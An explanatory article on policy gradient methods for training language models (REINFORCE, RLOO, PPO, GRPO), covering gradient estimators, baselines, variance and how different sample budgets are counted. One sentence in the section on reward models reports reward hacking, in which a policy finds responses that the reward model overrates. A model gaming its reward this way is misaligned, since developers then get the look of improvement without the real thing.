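# Sample Efficiency of Policy Gradient Methods for Training Language Models from Feedback

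## How language models are trained with policy gradients

Policy gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that sample outputs from a model, score each one, and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers have applied them to language models since 2019, first to summaries and chatbot answers that people had judged, and more recently to mathematics and programming problems that a computer can grade.

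The sample efficiency of a policy gradient method is the improvement it yields per unit of a budget, such as per response sampled or per human judgement collected. Both cost money, since a large model may write tens of thousands of words before it reaches an answer, and people read slowly. A method that needs half as many responses to reach the same quality can halve the cost of sampling, which is one of the largest costs in a training run, though it may increase another cost.

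### The training loop

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt $x$ and the part of the response written so far, it gives every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) a probability. The probability of a whole response $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_{<2})\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_{<T})$$

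Here $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before token $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a distribution over possible actions, and in this setting the policy is the model being trained.

The policy starts as a language model that has already been trained. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier stages in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which for Meta's Llama 3 was more than 15 trillion tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, usually written by people. Some developers skip this second stage.

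The training program then draws a batch of prompts from a dataset. The policy generates one or more complete responses, called rollouts, to each prompt, sampling every token at random according to the policy's probabilities. Something outside the policy gives each rollout a numerical reward. An optimiser shifts $\theta$ slightly to make the better-rewarded rollouts more probable, and the updated policy generates the next batch. According to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a run often repeats this loop for thousands or millions of batches.

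The reward can come from a verifier, a program that checks the response. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used verifiers to train a reasoning model. For a mathematics problem, the verifier compared the final answer with a reference answer and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code against test cases.

Nobody can write such a program for politeness or clarity, so for those qualities developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

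$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen over it, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the fit, because comparisons reveal only differences. A reward of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to other rewards.

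In the standard procedure, people provide judgements only at this stage, and the reward model can then score millions of rollouts without further human input. The risk is reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen this happen in large runs.

### The score-function gradient

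The aim of the update is to raise the expected reward, which is the average over every response the policy might give:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

An optimiser needs the gradient of $J$, the list of slopes that shows how $J$ changes as each parameter changes. In this sum $\theta$ appears in the probabilities and nowhere else. Once a response exists as text, its reward is a fixed number. The gradient is therefore

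$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

That formula is correct and useless, because the sum runs over more possible responses than any computer could list. Sampling would help if the sum were an average weighted by the policy's probabilities, and a rule from elementary calculus turns it into one. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and substitution gives

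$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own rollouts, so a program can estimate it by sampling some rollouts, computing the bracket for each, and taking the mean. This estimate is the score-function gradient. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the sum of the gradients of the individual tokens' log-probabilities, which standard software computes automatically.

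The reward enters only as a multiplier. The method never asks how the reward would change if the response were slightly different, so the reward needs no slope and no formula. A compiler's pass or fail is enough, and so is a thumbs-up. (Differentiating the reward through the output, which gives a pathwise gradient, does require that slope.)

For example, suppose a policy has one parameter, $z$, and answers "yes" with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and "no" otherwise. "Yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0. When $p=0.2$, the exact slope of the expected reward with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)=0.16$. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p=0.8$ for "yes" and $-p=-0.2$ for "no". Multiplying each gradient by its reward gives an estimate of 0.8 for a "yes" rollout and 0 for a "no" rollout. On average, one rollout in five is a "yes", so the mean estimate equals the exact slope of 0.16, although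 each single estimate is either 0.8 or 0.

Subtracting a fixed number $b$, called a baseline, from the reward does not change the average gradient estimate, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero: $\sum_y\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\sum_y\pi=\nabla 1=0$. With $b=0.2$ in the example, the estimate is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ for "yes" and $(-0.2)\times(-0.2)=0.04$ for "no". The average is still 0.16, but the two estimates are closer together, which is why practical algorithms use some kind of baseline. The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better the rollout did than expected.

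### REINFORCE and RLOO

REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) is the simplest algorithm built on this identity. It samples from the policy, subtracts a baseline from the reward, and takes a gradient step. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) proposed using it to train language models on human preferences. Their version treats the whole response as one action with one reward, and its simplest baseline is a running average of all the rewards so far in training.

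That average ignores the prompt. A reward of 0.5 might be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, deals with this by sampling $K$ rollouts for the same prompt and giving each one the average of the others as its baseline:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Each rollout contributes to the gradient and to the baselines for the other rollouts in its group. The baseline for a rollout excludes that rollout's own reward, $R_i$, because a baseline is only guaranteed to leave the gradient estimate unbiased if $b$ does not depend on the rollout it applies to.

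### PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and video games. PPO later became the dominant method in early large-scale training from human feedback, including the training of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which preceded ChatGPT. It adds to REINFORCE a second network that estimates an advantage for each token, and a rule that makes it safer to take several optimiser steps on the same batch of rollouts.

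Each round of PPO starts by sampling a batch of rollouts from the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The program stores the probability that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ assigned to each sampled token.

Next come the rewards. The reward model scores only finished responses, so its number belongs to the last token. Every token also carries a small charge, the KL penalty, for departing from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The reward for token $t$ is

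$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\quad\text{(plus the reward model's score at the last token)}$$

If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the reference model gave 0.25, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69, and with $\beta=0.04$ the penalty is 0.028. If the policy is less likely than the reference model to produce the token, the penalty is negative and acts as a small bonus. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. PPO in effect maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times that divergence.

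The exact solution of this trade-off has a simple form, given by both Zeng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues in their surveys:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, but one scores a point higher. With $\beta=0.5$, the ideal policy is $e^2$, or about 7, times as likely to produce the higher-scoring response. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A small $\beta$ therefore lets tiny differences in score strongly affect the model's behaviour, which is harmless only if those differences are real. Ahmadian and colleagues consider the KL penalty crucial when the reward is a learned model, because responses lose coherence without it. Lambert notes that many training runs with verifiers omit it.

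The second network is the critic. It reads a partial response and predicts the total reward still to come, $V_t$. The difference between successive predictions shows whether a token helped:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and language model training almost always sets it to 1. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up the present difference and the future ones, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

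$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

Suppose a response has three tokens, the critic predicts 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 just before each of them, and the response receives a reward of 1. Ignoring the KL penalty, the differences between each prediction and the next, or the reward after the last one, are $+0.3$, $-0.1$ and $+0.4$. With $\lambda=0$, these differences are the advantages, so the second token has a negative advantage even though the response succeeded, because the critic's prediction fell after it. With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and each token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made before it, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. With $\lambda=0.95$, a common default, the advantages are 0.57, 0.28 and 0.4.

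$\lambda$ sets how much the training signal relies on the critic. Low values give steadier estimates, but the critic's errors carry over into them. *DeepSeek-R1* compared PPO with GRPO, a critic-free method, on competition mathematics. PPO did considerably worse at $\lambda=0.95$, but most of the gap disappeared at $\lambda=1$. DeepSeek's researchers had invented GRPO and tested only one mid-sized model in this comparison, but the result is consistent with a general difficulty with critics. It is hard to predict the outcome of a long piece of reasoning from its first half, particularly when the model may go back and correct itself.

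With advantages in hand, the optimiser can start changing $\theta$. After its first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the rollouts, and the score-function identity requires rollouts from the current policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If a token had probability 0.10 under the old policy and has probability 0.13 under the new one, its ratio $\rho_t$ is 1.3. The token is weighted by 1.3 because the new policy would produce it 1.3 times as often. At the first step, every ratio is 1, so the gradient of $\rho_tA_t$ is $A_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the ordinary policy gradient.

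Left alone, the optimiser could keep pushing a ratio up for as long as the advantage was positive, on the strength of one old rollout. PPO removes the incentive by maximising the smaller of two terms:

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. With the ratio of 1.3, a limit of $\varepsilon=0.2$ and an advantage of $+1$, the first term is 1.3 and the second is clipped to 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant with zero gradient, so the token contributes nothing more to the update until the next batch. Its probability stays at about 0.13, though it may rise further because updates for other tokens change the same parameters.

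When the policy has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term. With the same ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of $-1$, the unclipped term is $-1.3$ and the clipped term is $-1.2$. The minimum is $-1.3$, which still varies with $\theta$, so training continues to lower the token's probability. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only when the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction.

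The limit of 0.2 is a convention from the 2017 paper. DeepSeek-AI set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which allows a token's probability to grow elevenfold before the limit takes effect. DeepSeek-AI explained that a low limit cuts off the gradient for many tokens, while a high one risks instability.

PPO then makes several passes over the batch, recomputing the ratios each time, before discarding the rollouts and generating new ones. Lambert describes one to four optimiser steps per batch as common practice for language models. Many runs take only one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. DAPO, a published recipe for training reasoning models, takes 16. Tülu 3, an open model family, used 4 for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models but only 1 for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. A rollout's staleness is the number of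 updates made to the policy since it generated that rollout.

In large systems, one program generates the rollouts and another computes the gradients, often on different machines and with different numerical shortcuts. As a result, the two programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. To correct for the mismatch, many training frameworks now multiply each token's contribution by a second ratio, between the two programs' probabilities. They cap that ratio at a value such as 2 so that no single token dominates the update.

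### GRPO

The critic requires a lot of memory and compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it as typically the same size as the policy, and it also has to be trained. The hardware may have to hold four large networks at once during a PPO run: the policy, reference model, reward model and critic.

Group relative policy optimization, GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and does without the critic. For each prompt, the old policy generates a group of $G$ rollouts. The reward model or verifier scores them. A rollout's advantage is the number of standard deviations, $\sigma_R$, by which its reward lies above or below the group's mean reward, $\bar R$:

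$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Take one mathematics problem and a group of 8 rollouts, of which 2 reach the correct answer and earn 1 while the other 6 earn 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each correct rollout gets $(1-0.25)/0.433=+1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$. The two correct rollouts together weigh as much as the six wrong ones, so the group's advantages sum to zero. (Code that divides by 7 instead of 8 when it computes the standard deviation gives $+1.62$ and $-0.54$, a difference of no consequence.)

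Every token in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage. A correct rollout may contain a blunder followed by a recovery, and GRPO reinforces both. The rest of the update resembles PPO, with the same ratio and the same clipping at each token. The objective is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

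where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$ and $D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty.

The penalty has moved. PPO subtracts it from the reward, so it passes through the critic and the advantage, whereas GRPO subtracts it directly from the objective. For each token GRPO computes

$$D=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

For the token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference model, this is $0.5+0.69-1=0.19$, where the plain logarithm gave 0.69. The two quantities have the same average over tokens sampled from the current policy, but this one is never negative. DeepSeek-AI preferred the penalty's new position because PPO adds up the penalty over the whole response, which may discourage long responses, and the company wanted its model to reason at length.

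Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all succeed, as Lambert discusses. If 4 of the 8 rollouts are correct, each correct one gets $+1$, but if only 1 is correct, it gets $+2.65$. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, on the view that this weighting is a bias. Lambert sees a drawback in leaving it out, since a rare success on a hard problem may be exactly the rollout to learn from. Without the division, GRPO's advantage equals RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. For the group with 2 correct out of 8, RLOO gives $+0.86$ to each correct rollout and $-0.29$ to each incorrect one, while Dr. GRPO gives $+0.75$ and $-0.25$.

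The factor $1/|y_i|$ spreads a rollout's advantage over its tokens, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Each token has a weight of $-0.0058$ in a wrong 100-token answer, but $-0.00058$ in a wrong 1,000-token answer. DAPO avoids this by averaging over all the tokens in the batch, and Dr. GRPO does so by dividing by a fixed maximum length.

GRPO has no critic to store or train, and no $\lambda$ to tune. If a verifier replaces the reward model, GRPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and without a KL penalty it needs only the policy. However, it doesn't compute a separate advantage for each token, and it needs more rollouts per prompt. PPO can learn from a single rollout because the critic estimates the expected reward to compare it with. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group's mean, so the advantage in a group of one is always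 zero. The original GRPO run sampled 64 rollouts per question, and DeepSeek's later R1 runs sampled 16.

Some of these rollouts are wasted. If all 8 in a group are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then produces no gradient apart from the KL penalty, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, but all 8 responses still had to be generated and checked.

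### What "sample" can mean

When PPO was introduced, a sample was one time step in a simulator. In language model training, "sample" can refer to several things that require different amounts of resources, and it is not always clear which one a claim of sample efficiency refers to.

Samples are most commonly counted in rollouts. If the reward model or verifier scores each rollout once, the number of rollouts is also the number of reward queries. The query count matters when scoring takes up most of the time or compute, as it can when a verifier has to run a long test suite.

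The number of generated tokens tracks compute use better than the number of rollouts does. A rollout on a hard reasoning problem can run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens, and generating them is often the slowest part of training. A method that trains the policy to write longer answers can generate several times as many tokens as another method that uses the same number of rollouts.

The number of distinct prompts is a separate limit, because a prompt is usable only if its responses can be graded. DeepSeek-AI gathered 7,655 competition programming problems from two websites that do not publish their test cases, so it had to use a language model to write programs that generate tests, then filter the tests against known correct and incorrect solutions. A group of 16 rollouts uses one such prompt, while 16 single rollouts could use 16.

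Reward models can be trained on human comparisons of responses. Liu and colleagues assume a limited annotation budget and study which pairs of responses to show to which people to improve the reward model most. This budget is separate from the number of rollouts. A reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons may score 10 million responses, and a run with a verifier needs no comparisons. A language model can also make the comparisons. For R1's helpfulness reward model, another language model judged the pairs, and 66,000 pairs remained after filtering.

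Last, there are optimiser steps, the number of times that $\theta$ changes. More steps per batch means more computation on the same rollouts.

The published settings for R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek-AI trained with verifiers alone, give most of these counts for one real run. Each optimiser step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts, so the full run of 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million. The policy generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, enough for 16 steps, over 650 rounds. Verifiers marked all of the answers, so the reward used no human comparisons. The token count is harder to estimate because the maximum response length doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. The number of distinct questions is also uncertain, because the stated 1.6 passes through the data imply about 208,000 questions, while the same paper's list of reasoning prompts totals roughly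 80,000.

Two hypothetical runs show how the more sample-efficient run can depend on which budget is measured. Both start from the same model, use the same reward model and stop at the same score on the same test. Run A uses PPO with one rollout for each of 20,000 prompts. Its responses average 1,500 tokens, and it takes four optimiser steps per batch of 400 rollouts. Run B uses GRPO with 16 rollouts for each of 2,500 prompts. Its responses average 500 tokens, and it takes one optimiser step per batch of 400 rollouts.

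| Budget | Run A (PPO) | Run B (GRPO) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (reward queries) | 20,000 | 40,000 | A |
| Generated tokens | 30 million | 20 million | B |
| Distinct prompts | 20,000 | 2,500 | B |
| Human comparisons | 10,000 | 10,000 | equal |
| Optimiser steps | 200 | 100 | B |

Run A is twice as efficient as run B per rollout, but run B is eight times as efficient per prompt and generates a third fewer tokens. A team with a small set of hard problems would choose run B, and one that pays for every reward query would choose run A. None of the rows accounts for the critic, which run A has to train and hold in memory and run B doesn't use.

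## How noise in the gradient estimate sets the number of rollouts needed

A gradient estimated from only a few rollouts can be far from the true value, as in the yes-or-no example, where single rollouts gave 0.8 or 0 for a true slope of 0.16. Averaging $n$ independent rollouts divides the variance of the estimate by $n$. The number of rollouts a method needs therefore depends on its relative variance, which is the variance of a one-rollout estimate divided by the square of the true gradient. If the relative variance is 50, averaging 50 rollouts brings the typical error down to the size of the gradient.

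### Why a baseline cuts the noise

Suppose a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability, and a reward model scores the better one 11 and the other 10. If the policy has a single parameter, as before, the gradient of the log-probability is $+0.5$ for the better answer and $-0.5$ for the worse one. Multiplying by the rewards gives gradient estimates of 5.5 and $-5$. Their average, 0.25, is the correct gradient, but each estimate is off by 5.25. The relative variance is $(5.25/0.25)^2=441$.

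Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 removes the reward that the two answers had in common, which caused all of the noise. The rewards become $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, both estimates equal 0.25, and one rollout gives the exact gradient.

Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the average gradient estimate, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's responses to each prompt, and multiplying it by $b(x)$ still gives an average of zero.

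*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that subtracting a baseline at each token doesn't bias the gradient estimate if the baseline depends only on the prompt and the tokens written so far. PPO's critic supplies such a baseline. RLOO's baseline, the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt, also adds no bias, because the policy samples those rollouts independently.

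If the baseline is instead the mean of the whole group, the rollout's own share of it, $R_i/G$, cancels $1/G$ of the average gradient. This is where the factor of $(G-1)/G$ between Dr. GRPO and RLOO comes from. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a two-line proof that the shrinkage is the same for every rollout. If $b_i$ is the mean of the other rewards and $\mu$ the mean of all of them, then $G\mu=R_i+(G-1)b_i$, and so

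$$R_i-\mu=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

A group of 2 rollouts loses half its gradient this way, and a group of 64 loses less than 2%. A higher learning rate makes up the difference as long as the group size stays fixed.

### Rare successes

With a verifier that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, the noise depends on how often the policy succeeds. Take the one-parameter policy again, with success rate $p$ and no baseline. A success gives an estimate of $1-p$ and a failure gives 0. The mean is $p(1-p)$ and the mean square is $p(1-p)^2$, so the variance is

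$$p(1-p)^2-p^2(1-p)^2=p(1-p)^3$$

and dividing by the squared mean gives a relative variance of

$$\frac{p(1-p)^3}{p^2(1-p)^2}=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

A policy that solves a problem with probability $p$ needs about 1 rollout for the signal to equal the noise at $p=0.5$, 9 at $p=0.1$ and 99 at $p=0.01$. Even with 99 rollouts at $p=0.01$, there is a 37% chance that all of them fail and the estimate is zero.

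A baseline does not help much here. With the expected reward as the baseline, $b=p$, the relative variance becomes $(1-2p)^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, which is zero at $p=0.5$ but still 97 at $p=0.01$. At $p=0.9$ the baseline raises the relative variance from 0.11 to 7.1, because the rare failure now gives an estimate of 0.81 and the common success only 0.01. The expected reward is usually recommended as the best baseline, and *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this by assuming that the squared length of the log-probability gradient is uncorrelated with the reward. That assumption fails in the one-parameter policy, where failures at $p=0.9$ have a squared gradient 81 times that of successes. It is more plausible for long responses, which add up gradients from thousands of tokens whether or not the final answer is right.

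In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) define the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the inverse of the relative variance, as the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of the estimate. They show that, for a smooth objective and one standard step size, the guaranteed improvement from an update is proportional to $1-1/\text{SNR}$, which reaches zero when signal equals noise. A smaller step restores the guarantee but slows progress. With the best step size for the noise level, the guaranteed improvement is $\text{SNR}/(1+\text{SNR})$ of what the exact gradient would give. At $p=0.01$, this fraction is one half with 99 rollouts and 9% with 10.

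Zhang and colleagues also bound the ratio for a group of $N$ rollouts by $4Np(1-p)$ when $p$ is below 1/4 or above 3/4. For 8 rollouts at $p=0.01$, the bound is 0.32. Since September 2025, their preprint has carried a notice that they are investigating an issue in it, without identifying which result is in doubt. A direct calculation with RLOO for the one-parameter policy gives a ratio of 0.08, which is at least consistent with the bound.

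### Groups that split and groups that don't

GRPO and RLOO get nothing from a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward. If each of $G$ independent rollouts succeeds with probability $p$, all of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
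|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula gives the same value for success rates of $p$ and $1-p$, so training wastes as many groups on a problem the policy solves 90% of the time as on one it solves 10% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) defines medium difficulty as the range in which at least 80% of groups are mixed. For groups of 8, that means success rates between about 0.18 and 0.82. Larger groups widen the range, but on very hard prompts the chance of a mixed group grows more slowly than the number of rollouts. At $p=0.01$, going from 8 rollouts to 64 takes eight times as much sampling and makes a mixed group six times as likely.

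Real datasets contain many prompts with solve rates near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to measured solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of 8 would be uniform. Drawing groups of 8 from the logged attempts gave a figure within two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 1,000 problems from DAPO-17k, another mathematics dataset. A 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved 34% of the problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model never solved 25.8%.

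A problem with a 1% success rate has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 50 tries, so 50 failures don't show that success is impossible. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with success rates at or near zero the "dead zone", and the two cases need different remedies. More sampling will eventually produce a success if the rate is 1%, but not if it is zero. Trainers can also avoid wasting rollouts on these problems by choosing prompts by success rate.

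The formula applies to one prompt at a time. If half of the prompts have a success rate of 0.01 and the other half 0.99, about 8% of groups of 8 are mixed, but applying the formula to the average rate of 0.5 predicts 99%. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) compares observed groups with the formula at the average reward, but treats the gap as descriptive only.

Many training programs discard uniform groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantages in the remaining groups are then biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. For example, a mixed group of 8 has a mean reward of at least 0.125. If the true success rate is 0.01, a failed rollout in that group gets an advantage of $-0.125$ or lower, when the correct value is $-0.01$. The harm is limited because the discarded groups would have contributed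 zero to the gradient anyway, so discarding them rescales RLOO's average gradient over the batch without changing its direction.

### How dividing by the standard deviation reweights prompts

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in a large group approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The expected gradient for a prompt is then

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\,\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

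*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the success rate on a prompt, while RLOO maximises the average of $p$. Relative to RLOO, GRPO multiplies the weight on a prompt by 2 when its success rate is 0.5 and by about 10 when it is 0.01 or 0.99. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, calls this uneven weighting a "question-level difficulty bias".

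In the one-parameter policy, $\nabla_\theta p=p(1-p)$, so a prompt at $p=0.01$ contributes about 1/25 as much to the gradient as a prompt at $p=0.5$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the reward raises this to about 1/5.

That comparison assumes very large groups. For a group with $k$ successes, Bay and Yearick derive the exact update:

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Here $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the successful and failed rollouts, and the factor in front is the group's standard deviation. Averaging over the possible values of $k$ shows that small groups achieve much less of the reweighting. With groups of 8, a prompt at $p=0.05$ gets 54% of its large-group gradient. Reaching 95% would take a group of 69, compared with 11 for a prompt at $p=0.5$. At $p=0.01$, groups of 8 give only 26%, so the prompt contributes about 1/18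 as much as an evenly balanced one, compared with 1/5 in large groups. Nearly every mixed group at that success rate has exactly one success, so GRPO divides by a standard deviation of 0.33 when the true value is 0.10.

A larger group also raises the cap on a single rollout's advantage. *Max Out GRPO Signal* points out that the normalised advantage of a rare success with probability $p$ grows as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, without limit as $p$ falls. But in a group of $G$ rollouts it cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for 8 rollouts.

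On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of gradient weight on extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. They also simulate training on 6,000 one-parameter prompts, where GRPO improves the hardest ones and Dr. GRPO stalls. The simulation confirms the arithmetic, but it contains no language model, so experiments are needed to determine whether a real model does better with or without the division.

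### One advantage per response or one per token

An algorithm can treat the whole response as one action and multiply the sum of its tokens' gradients by the total reward. It can also treat each token as an action and multiply that token's gradient by the rewards still to come. In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Eric Jang (2026) corrects a podcast claim that the token-by-token version has higher variance.

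If the only reward arrives at the end, as with a verifier, the two versions are identical because the reward still to come is the same at every position. When individual tokens receive rewards, the token-by-token version has lower variance. A token cannot influence earlier rewards, so including them only adds noise.

Suppose a response consists of two independent coin flips, each with its own parameter, and each heads gives a reward of 1. For the second flip's parameter, the token-by-token estimate is 0.5 for heads and 0 for tails, so its mean is 0.25 and its variance is 0.0625. If the algorithm multiplies by the total reward instead, the four possible estimates are 1, 0.5, $-0.5$ and 0. The mean is still 0.25, but the variance is 0.3125, five times as high.

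He et al. prove that a single score for the whole response is enough for an unbiased gradient estimate if the score equals the sum of the unknown token rewards. Their theorem covers the estimate's average, and the coin-flip example shows how much the estimate can vary around it. According to Jang, laboratories usually score whole responses because token rewards are hard to define for most language tasks. PPO's KL penalty is an exception because it can be computed for each token.

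Jang traces the original mistake to how variance grows with sequence length. The variance of a sum of $T$ terms contains $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so in the worst case it grows as $T^2$, regardless of how the algorithm defines an action. This worst case requires the tokens' terms to be positively correlated. Without the reward factor, the tokens' gradients are uncorrelated, by the same argument that shows baselines don't bias the gradient estimate, so any quadratic growth must come from multiplying them by a shared reward.

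### Pairs of rollouts and the best group size

Zhou and colleagues show that RLOO's gradient estimate for a prompt is an average over all pairs of rollouts in the group. Writing $s_i$ for the log-probability gradient of rollout $i$, each pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\,(s_i-s_j)(R_i-R_j)$$

An average of this kind over pairs is called a U-statistic. Pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing to the average. Eight rollouts make 28 pairs, of which 16 have unequal rewards if four rollouts succeed and only 7 do if one succeeds. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) lists the number of pairs with unequal rewards among several measures of learning signal that all peak at a success rate of one half.

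The theory of U-statistics splits the error into uncorrelated parts. For a batch of $B$ prompts with $G$ rollouts each, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the mean squared error exactly:

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient varies from prompt to prompt. The constant $c_2$ measures the noise that would remain if the algorithm knew every prompt's expected reward, and $c_3$ measures the extra noise from estimating that expected reward from the group.

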